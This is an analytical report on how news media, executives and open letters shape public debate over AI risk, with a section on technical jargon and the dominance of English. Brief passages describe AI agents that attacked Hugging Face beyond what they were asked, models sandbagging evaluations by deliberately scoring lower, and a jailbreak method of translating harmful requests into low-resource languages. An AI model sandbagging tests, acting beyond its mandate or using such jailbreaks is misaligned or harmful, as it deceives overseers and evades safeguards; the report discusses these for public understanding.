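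*Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026), also a study of 2025, coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and found 47% positive and 21% negative. In trade magazines, 54% were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in the national news media. The tone depended on the subject. Articles about strategy or profits tended to be positive, while the critical ones were mostly about regulation, employees or firms that did not use AI. The three journalists who conducted the study did not count sources, but had the impression that executives and enthusiasts dominated. A strong business presence was to be expected, though, because they had searched only for articles linking AI to companies.

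### Which risks get into the news

Whom journalists quote probably affects which dangers readers hear about, but the studies of risk coverage don't record sources, so they can't test this directly. The broadest of these studies, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms mentioned in 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found harms mentioned in 16,312 of the articles.

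About half of those articles (50.6%) reported societal risks such as job losses, election misinformation and deception. About a third (32.9%) reported legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.2% reported existential risks, meaning human extinction or loss of control over AI systems, and 1.9% reported environmental risks. Of all the articles collected, including those that reported no harm, under 3% reported existential risk. This is evidence against the common complaint that journalists mainly portray AI as a killer robot.

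The ranking of risks hardly changed from region to region. Societal risks came first everywhere, appearing in 43.0% of the articles in the Middle East, 50.9% in North America, 52.2% in Europe and 55.6% in Africa. Legal risks came second, at 29.5% in Asia and a high of 38.3% in Oceania. Existential risks got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and the least in Africa. In North America the share was 6.7%.

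These percentages depend on classifications by GPT-4o, which made many mistakes. Allaham and colleagues dropped the categories it identified poorly and kept six in which it found at least 70% of the examples that people had labelled. A gap of two percentage points between regions may therefore mean little.

Their second study covers fewer countries, but the classification was more accurate. In Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team sorted harms from 12,385 articles in six countries into seven categories. The three with the widest coverage were these:

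| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

An objector in Johannesburg is more likely to have read about inequality, while one in London is more likely to have read about criminals and hostile states. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history makes social justice more prominent there, but say local scholars would be needed to interpret such differences properly.

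American outlets also differ by political leaning. Right-wing outlets devoted 43.1% of their articles on AI harms to malicious use, compared with 36.2% in left-wing outlets, and 36.1% to discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9%. They also disagreed about what the harms were. Right-wing outlets warned that government would "make AI woke" or that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets warned of far-right propaganda and of mortgage software that turns down applicants of color. A remedy for one side's complaint could easily look like a problem to the other.

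On system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Across the 27 countries, right-wing outlets also mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Existential risk appeared in 23.1% of right-wing articles in Oceania, but the sample has so few of these articles that the figure may be based on a handful of stories.

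Both studies include only free English-language articles, and neither includes any from Latin America. Researchers could retrieve only 26% of the articles selected for the larger study and 17.5% of those selected for the smaller one, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Paywalled newspapers can often afford specialist reporters, so the samples may be missing some of the best-informed coverage. In India and South Africa, the English-language press reaches only part of the population.

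Readers may take in a story's tone more than the particular risk it describes. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to infer the lesson of 8,924 AI articles from English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were more likely to have a cautionary lesson, by about 15 percentage points. But North American news is more negative in general, and the gap fell to 5 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was.

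In North America, about 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of articles from the same outlets that weren't mainly about AI. So American and Canadian readers may get a more worrying picture of AI than readers in India do, even though their newspapers cover AI less negatively than most other subjects. The articles only run to September 2024, so the comparison may no longer hold.

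### What it means to be quoted

People usually conclude from this evidence that industry runs the debate, and Nielsen comes close to saying so in his review of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Besides the British count, he cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices, and a survey of 30 studies, most of which found positive evaluations of AI and an economic angle in the coverage. But he also cites computer scientists who complain to him in private about relentlessly negative coverage, and the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented a taste for extinction stories that she calls the "AI panic".

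Quotation counts are weaker evidence of industry control than they look, because they classify people by employer, whatever their opinions. OpenAI's Jason Kwon counted as an industry source when he told Australian politicians that his company's response was not good enough, just as an executive praising a new product does. A safety researcher who thinks her own company is reckless also counts as one.

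Readers may also discount what executives tell them. Carma reports that media coverage showed more trust in AI than audiences did in almost 70% of the markets it studied. That gap would be hard to explain if coverage alone determined opinion. None of these counts measures how coverage affects voters' concern about AI.

Other evidence suggests that the counts understate industry's presence. In 2019 the Reuters Institute researchers searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% of these academics who had an industry affiliation received 64.8% of all the mentions, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the experts in each country had never appeared in these outlets.

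The reason for this is less clear. Company press offices promote the research of academics who work with them, but companies also like to hire people who are already famous. One can't infer a scientist's views from an industry tie. But a reporter who calls a professor for an independent view may be calling someone on a technology company's payroll, so reporters should ask about industry ties.

The best evidence that sources matter comes from the tone of individual articles. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading US dailies, describes their AI coverage as mostly cautious and more about everyday uses than speculative futures, which is evidence against the idea that the elite press simply passes on hype. However, the tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This doesn't prove that including a critic changes the tone,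 because reporters may look for critics when a story is already bad for the company. Still, it makes it more worrying that 60% of one set of Indonesian articles had a single source, usually from business.

The incidents of 2026 gave journalists a different kind of story, in which they could quote Hugging Face on the July attack, and the prime minister and the opposition on the Medicare breach, as well as OpenAI. The developer could not define the problem alone, which fits Schlesinger's objection to Hall. But the new sources were mostly other powerful institutions, as indexing predicts. A new count is needed to establish whether patients' groups or unions got more than their usual 4%.

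### Money between AI organisations and newsrooms

AI companies pay some of the organisations that report on them. OpenAI has signed agreements to license journalism from the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp and Vox Media, among others. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), news executives name licensing as a possible new source of revenue as AI disrupts traffic to their websites. Other publishers have gone to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, so it has a financial interest in a ruling against them.

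Philanthropies concerned about AI risk also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and funds their placements in newsrooms, including Time. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Vox's Future Perfect section has told readers that one of its donors is a foundation whose backer invested early in Anthropic. Vox's parent company also has an agreement with OpenAI, so the section has financial ties to two rival developers.

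Listing these ties is easier than showing that they change what gets published. Vox ran Kelsey Piper's report on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, less than two weeks before Vox Media announced its deal with the company, so the prospect of the deal evidently did not stop that story. But one article can't rule out that reporters avoided other stories, since those decisions would leave no trace. A better test would track coverage in newsrooms before and after they sign a deal and compare it with coverage in similar newsrooms that never signed one. Meanwhile, disclosure at least lets readers judge for themselves.

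The philanthropic money raises a harder problem than the licensing money because it pays for something newsrooms lack. A local paper that can't afford an AI specialist may reasonably accept a funded one. But the funder then influences which subject gets a specialist, even if it never sees a draft. For example, a foundation worried about human extinction is unlikely to fund a reporter to cover warehouse surveillance.

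### Getting round the newsroom

Companies no longer need a reporter to reach the public. They publish blog posts and research papers, and their executives give long interviews on podcasts whose hosts have no duty to call a critic. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that 22% of Americans surveyed had come across Joe Rogan discussing or commenting on news in the previous week. Rogan has interviewed both Musk and Altman. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that about a fifth of American adults regularly got news from influencers on social media, as did 37% of those under 30. These figures cover news in general, so they show how many people an executive could reach, not how many have heard one talk about AI safety.

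A critic who would get one sentence in a newspaper can also speak at length on a podcast. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has offered funding to online creators who explain the risks. Technology companies pay creators to promote AI products. In either case, viewers may trust the creator more than the sponsor and overlook who paid.

Chatbots are a smaller but growing source of news. In the same 2025 report, 7% of people surveyed across dozens of countries used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. Much of the information in chatbots' answers comes from journalists. In a May 2026 press release carried by MarTech Series, a company that sells public relations software said that journalism made up 27% of the links that AI systems cite and paid content just 0.3%. The company has an obvious interest in persuading customers that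 press coverage is valuable. But if the figures are roughly right, the narrow sourcing of news articles carries over into chatbots' answers, and press offices have another reason to get their executives quoted.

A chatbot's answers about its own developer involve a conflict of interest that newspapers don't have. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI handled the Medicare breach well, for example, is asking OpenAI's own product. The answer may be fair, but the user has no editor to contact and can't easily see which sources were left out.

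### What newsrooms have tried

The simplest remedy is for newsrooms to count their sources. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that their outlet had begun to record the gender of its sources, because reporters "always end up going back to certain people". The BBC has done this on a larger scale since 2017 through its 50:50 project, in which programme teams count the men and women they put on air and compare results each month. By April 2019, about three-quarters of the English-language programmes that had taken part for at least a year reported that at least half of their contributors were women. The teams volunteered and did their own counting, so these results may overstate how well the method works. Still, the project shows that producers working to daily deadlines can find new people, which AI reporters say they have no time to do. A newsroom could count its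 sources by employer in the same way.

Vestergaard and colleagues want Danish journalists to interview employees, customers, unions, lawyers and companies that have decided against AI, and to check later whether the promised results arrived. They also propose public events where managers and staff discuss the technology. These suggestions from working journalists are sensible, but nobody has yet measured how they would affect coverage. The project, funded by the foundation Industriens Fond, set out to find ways to improve coverage of how companies use AI. Its list of missing voices therefore focuses on AI at work and largely leaves out people with no connection to these companies whom a frontier model might harm.

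Other remedies address reporters' lack of time and expertise. Britain's Science Media Centre, founded in 2002, collects comments from scientists when a story breaks and sends them to reporters, so that an academic's quotation can arrive as quickly as a company's. The reporter then depends on the centre to choose the scientists and to find out which of them also work for a developer.

Editors could also insist on a second source. Tuasikal and Gunawan note that two is the traditional minimum, but some of the Indonesian articles that met it used two or even three company sources. To improve AI coverage, the rule would have to require a source with no stake in the product.

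## How executives and leading scientists set the terms of debate

Executives and well-known scientists are often the first to define a danger from AI, which makes them what Hall called "primary definers", because frontier developers hold most of the evidence about it. Officials invite them to explain the danger because few other people can, and they also suggest what to do about it. Everyone else joins the debate after its vocabulary and a short list of remedies have been set.

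The word "pacing" spread among AI developers' employees, executives and state legislators in 2026. On 28 July, less than two weeks after news of the Hugging Face attack, employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Five state legislators used the phrase on 3 September, and Dario Amodei put it in the title of an essay on 12 September.

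The word "pacing" implies that AI development will continue and leaves only its speed open to debate. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't build its next model at all has to explain what is wrong with the word before making her case.

### Five public warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Anyone could sign online, and more than 30,000 people did, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

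In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers listed its signatories as AI scientists or "other notable figures". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement contained no remedy and didn't specify who should act, which made it easy for rivals to sign together. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, with extreme risks high on the agenda.

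The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was far more demanding. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". No government has imposed the ban. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* counted more than 850 public figures among the early signatories. Tens of thousands of people later added their names, many of them ordinary members of the public. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed five Nobel laureates, former members of Congress, Prince Harry and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who signed.

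Only employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, so Anthropic and OpenAI supplied about three-quarters of the signatures. The signatories ranged from Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist to recruiters and sales staff, and 267 of them withheld their names.

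Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask any company to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each wants an outside party to verify that all are slowing down together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI said it hoped to work with the government, other labs and the open-source community, but did not mention the wider public.

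Five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California responded by asking the companies to write the rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They said the framework should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

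Amodei went further than the employees had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, since he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

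1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

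Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would allow more time for public deliberation. But the public has no part in any of the three steps he outlines. He calls the second step "democratic coordination", meaning coordination among democratic countries rather than a democratic process.

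| Warning | Who could sign | What it asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone | A six-month pause in training the strongest models | No developer paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and notable figures | Global priority for the risk, with no specific action | Britain held a summit in November |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anyone | A ban until scientists agree and the public consents | No government imposed a ban |
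| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers | US support for tools to slow development | State legislators asked developers to negotiate a framework |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Written by one chief executive | Evaluators inside companies, then coordinated limits | OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too |

The two statements that anyone could sign asked developers to stop something, but the two that executives and their staff signed in large numbers did not. This difference may not reflect bad faith, since organisers often weaken a text to attract more signatures. Amodei's essay is an exception, because it asked more of his own company than his employees' statement had.

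Other prominent people defined the problem differently that summer. CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes a statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of an economic upheaval that could exceed the Industrial Revolution. Another open letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed it and had published its own position three days later, stressing misuse and the danger of authoritarian states taking the lead. These disagreements widened the debate, as indexing predicts, but mostly to other people who were already prominent.

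### Who was in the room

Open letters reach the public and politicians at the same time, but officials often hold briefings in private and choose the guests. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, invited about two dozen people to a closed forum on AI. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai attended, as did union and civil rights leaders. Two months earlier, the UN Security Council had held its first meeting on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were the two AI specialists who briefed it. Clark told the council that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone.

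The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, had a more exclusive group of signatories: President Trump, Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also names five people who attended without signing, all from technology companies (Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Palantir). That list is incomplete, so a union leader or an independent scientist may also have attended, but none signed.

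The accord is one page long and has no legal force. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves.

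These commitments partly provide the separation of powers that Cohen and Suzor recommend, because an auditor and a board committee can both question the engineers. But the findings go to the company's own directors, and the four commitments neither require anyone to publish them nor protect an auditor from dismissal after a critical report. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", but the commitments give the public no way to object.

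On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The administration was now using the word for existing products, while campaigners had used "superintelligence" for something they wanted governments to ban.

### What companies call safety

Developers also define safety less conspicuously, through the hundreds of pages they publish about it. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 such documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and took the top 25 results for each company, finishing the collection by July 2025. They then used critical discourse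 analysis, a close-reading method that examines how a text presents some people's authority as natural and what it leaves out.

De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies wrote a great deal about responsibility, meaning the duty to prevent future harm, but much less clearly about accountability, which the researchers define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies divided responsibility among themselves, governments, civil society and users. Google, for example, warned users against trusting a model more than its accuracy justified. If everyone is responsible for safety, a person harmed by a model may find it hard to establish who has to explain the harm to her.

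The companies asked for limited regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also compared their testing to the monitoring of nuclear plants and the flight testing of aircraft. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the uncertainty seem normal and present the companies as indispensable experts. But critics could also use the comparisons, because regulators in both industries can refuse permission to operate.

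The study shows how three companies write, but not whether readers believe them or legislators copy them. Two of the search terms were "responsibility" and "accountability", so it is unsurprising that the documents often discuss responsibility. Google's search ranking determined which documents the researchers saw, including those about Google. One researcher coded the full set. The study didn't compare the companies with airlines or drug companies, which may write about safety in much the same way. De and colleagues also count inclusion and equitable access as parts of safety, so they partly fault the companies for not meeting a definition that the companies never accepted.

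### Two camps and one word

Researchers outside the companies disagree about that definition too. Those who stress catastrophic risk, such as Hinton and Bengio, worry about systems that become more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might dominate the people who built them. On this view, it is a mistake to wait until harm has occurred, because nobody could repair the damage. The threat is also seen as one to everyone, so the question of whose safety is at stake hardly arises.

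The other camp starts with harm that has already happened, often while a system was working as its owner intended. Wang gives the example of hiring software that discriminates against women and racial minorities. These researchers first ask whose safety is at stake, because the people who benefit from such a system are seldom the people it harms. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, raised the same question at the time of the British summit in 2023, when she asked whether an abusive partner's threat to use deepfake photographs was not "existential" for the woman he threatened.

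The pause letter turned this difference into a public dispute. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper arguing that large language models string together plausible text without understanding it and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days that the letter misdirected attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They said the dangers came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with the letter on some remedies, including labels for synthetic media. They also wanted companies to be required to disclose their training data, and wanted the people most affected by AI, such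 as migrants, artists and gig workers, to help shape the rules.

In July 2023, Science published *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights. Without denying that advanced AI could be very dangerous, they argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow. In their view, a technical fix can't settle these questions, because a system's safety also depends on who deploys it, for what purpose and in what kind of society. They wanted "wider participation" in steering the technology, as quoted by De and colleagues.

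Wang shows why the definition of safety matters in practice. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety problem, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model that screens out female job applicants could be unsafe under the Blueprint but safe under SB 1047, and even a fair model might help someone build a weapon. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. The drawback is that companies and governments can claim to support safety while choosing the definition that is least burdensome for them.

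The camps disagree partly about whether public attention is scarce. If it is, attention to extinction takes attention away from discrimination, although experiments on readers have so far found little sign of this. The camps also disagree about whether harm comes from AI systems or from the companies behind them, but the incidents of 2026 weaken that contrast. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do, as the first camp had predicted, and a company had put them in a position to do it, as the second would stress. Independent auditors and compulsory disclosure would help with both problems.

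### Closing a debate or opening one

Executives' warnings can be read suspiciously, as a way to keep control with insiders by presenting the danger as so technical that only its makers can manage it and proposing remedies that leave those makers in charge. Commercial motives would fit this reading. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for selling shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions readers who took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of that sale. China's Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

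Most people may also watch a public argument without taking part in it. In 2025 Noortje Marres, Christian Katzenbach, Anders Kristian Munk and Anna Jobin introduced a set of studies of AI controversies in the journal Big Data & Society. They argue that these controversies can limit people's chances to take part as well as make technology more democratic, according to an announcement by Human-IST, Jobin's research institute in Switzerland, titled *Big Data & Society* (2025).

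On a more generous reading, the public would have heard little about these dangers if insiders had kept quiet. The pause letter prompted the reply from Bender and her colleagues, and Harris used the British summit to challenge its agenda. Amodei has also moved from voluntary commitments towards law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Legislators can amend a bill and hear witnesses against it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws, so states could still demand more.

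Mowshowitz joined the debate but rejected its terms. He complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If that is false, a company that races ahead to set a good example mostly makes everyone else race too. Amodei rules out stopping as infeasible and undesirable, so his five principles don't accommodate this objection.

Insiders do not always get their way. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Trump refused. The accord that followed provides for auditors but sets no limit on speed. This is evidence against the idea that executives control the outcome, but weaker evidence against the idea that they control which options are considered, because Amodei had already proposed the auditors.

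The two readings are compatible, because a warning can start a debate and also narrow it. Executives and independent scientists should be judged separately, since only the executives have a company to protect. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor eventually vetoed, showed the difference. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it, even though Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

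Researchers could get better evidence by tracking what happens after each warning rather than guessing at motives. They could measure whether people from outside the industry got a larger share of quotations and witness seats in the following months, and whether these people raised subjects that the original signatories had left out. Lobbying records would show whether companies support in private what they call for in public. Researchers could also compare debates that began with a warning with those that began with an incident, as Australia's did.

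The most direct test is to compare the laws that pass with what companies had already offered to accept. If Australia's planned bill contains only the compulsory breach reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have already welcomed, that would support the suspicious reading. If it also requires companies to publish their auditors' findings, or gives outsiders a right to challenge a release, people outside the industry will have added to the terms its leaders set.

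## Technical vocabulary, the dominance of English, and who is left out

A right to challenge a model's release would be of little use to someone who couldn't read the documents behind it. System cards and safety frameworks are full of specialist terms that are hard even for native English speakers to understand. Most of these documents are in English, so a virologist who works in Indonesian or Portuguese may struggle to dispute a company's account of a danger, even if they understand the danger better than the company's executives do.

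### Ordinary words with special meanings

Readers are more likely to notice an unfamiliar acronym than an ordinary word used with a special meaning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a briefing from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, contains the words "Safety training rarely occurs in non-English languages". Here "safety training" means training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which developers seldom do in any language except English, but an outsider might picture employees on a safety course. The same sentence mentions "high-resource languages", which means languages with plenty of digital text to train on and does not refer to wealth.

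A reader who wanted to object to a release on these grounds would also need to know that CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and that a benchmark is a standard test. She would then have to find out which languages the company had used in its own tests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards before release, uses terms that outsiders can easily misread. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to make a known threat. This means it must help a beginner make a weapon that already exists, and help more than the tools available in 2021 would have. But the framework defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A critic who complains that OpenAI tested its model on biology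 graduates instead of novices would be mistaken, because biology graduates count as novices. A stronger objection is that the framework sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful", so the company's staff decide what it means.

Technical terms can be explained in plain language. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by an expert body that the General Assembly created in 2025, explains "evaluation awareness" by stating that models may understand when someone is testing them. A model could then deliberately score lower on a test of dangerous abilities, either by its own choice or because a person told it to. A reader who knows this can ask a developer how it knows that the model wasn't hiding what it can do.

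Readability formulas miss most of the difficulty caused by technical vocabulary. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula considers only the length of words and sentences. It rates "The model may sandbag its evals" as suitable for a child of nine or ten, though few adults would know that it means the model may deliberately do badly on its tests. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) instead had language models rate texts by whether a reader needs expert background knowledge, and told them not to use readability formulas. Published scores of either kind are hard to find for system cards, so complaints that nobody can read the cards rest mainly on examples.

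Evidence about what the public understands is also thin. In a 2023 quiz by the Pew Research Center, 42% of American adults could say what a deepfake was, and 32% knew how large language models such as ChatGPT produce their answers. Those figures are old, but "deepfake" was already common in the news. Fewer people probably know "alignment", the researchers' term for making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. A reader who learns one company's terms may also have to learn the next company's, since *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that many system cards aren't yet comparable.

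### English first, translation later

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write their system cards and safety frameworks in English. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to translate the frameworks they publish, although more than two in five Californians speak a language other than English at home. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, writes its main technical reports in English, because AI researchers around the world read English. People in China who read only Chinese may therefore need a translator to find out what the company has built.

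International bodies translate more, but often only the summary. Governments at the 2023 British summit commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UK government's 2024 interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, had executive summaries in languages including Arabic and Chinese, and the 2025 edition had one in French. The French version of Bengio's website gives the title and abstract of Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in English.

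The UN has done better at translating its reports. It offers *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the secretary-general, in full in all six of its official languages. The Spanish edition of its scientific panel's *Preliminary Report* (United Nations, 2026) is dated the same month as the English one. Invitations are translated less consistently. On a Spanish-language page of its website, the United Nations (2026) announced its July conference on AI governance with the date in Spanish and the text in English. The six official languages don't include Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

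In the European Union, the AI Act has equal force in all 24 official languages, and citizens can usually answer the Commission's public consultations in any of them. But the experts who wrote the code of practice, which contains the deadlines for reporting incidents, drafted it in English. The draft declaration for India's AI summit that officials in Brussels sent to national delegations was also in English (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Its preamble includes a Hindi motto, translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

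Fewer than 20% of people speak English, according to *Notes from the AI Governance Center* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rest may also get less protection from AI models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, and the United Nations panel reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text.

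In 2023, three researchers at Brown University used a translation program to put harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave useful answers to 79% of them, compared with under 1% in English. The briefing from the developers' own industry body suggests that, three years later, they haven't finished fixing this. The problem matters to English speakers too, because an attacker can use the same method without knowing Zulu.

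### "Safety" in Chinese, French and Spanish

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety (protection against accidents and a system's own failures) from security (protection against attackers). Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, as in the terms for food safety and national security.

In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a text whose official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its single heading of *anquan* covers discrimination, cyberattacks, threats to national security and the possibility that future AI will try to seize control from humans. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but translating it as "safety" makes Beijing's concerns sound like Bengio's, while "security" makes them sound like a police matter. The same substitution occurs between English texts. The UN panel's report lists "safety and infrastructure" among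 its members' fields, while Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), an English account from Shanghai, has "security" in the corresponding place.

French has two words for safety and security, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but different industries use them in opposite ways. Nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for preventing accidents, while airports use it for keeping out bombs and use *sécurité* for preventing accidents. The *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), the French summary of Bengio's report, has *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in the header or footer of its first page.

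In Spanish, *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to signal more attention to crime and national security and less to bias. The old and new names are identical when translated word for word into Spanish, so a reader in Bogotá could miss the change of policy. The distinction that De and colleagues drew between responsibility and accountability is also awkward to express in Spanish, because *responsabilidad* can mean either, as well as legal liability.

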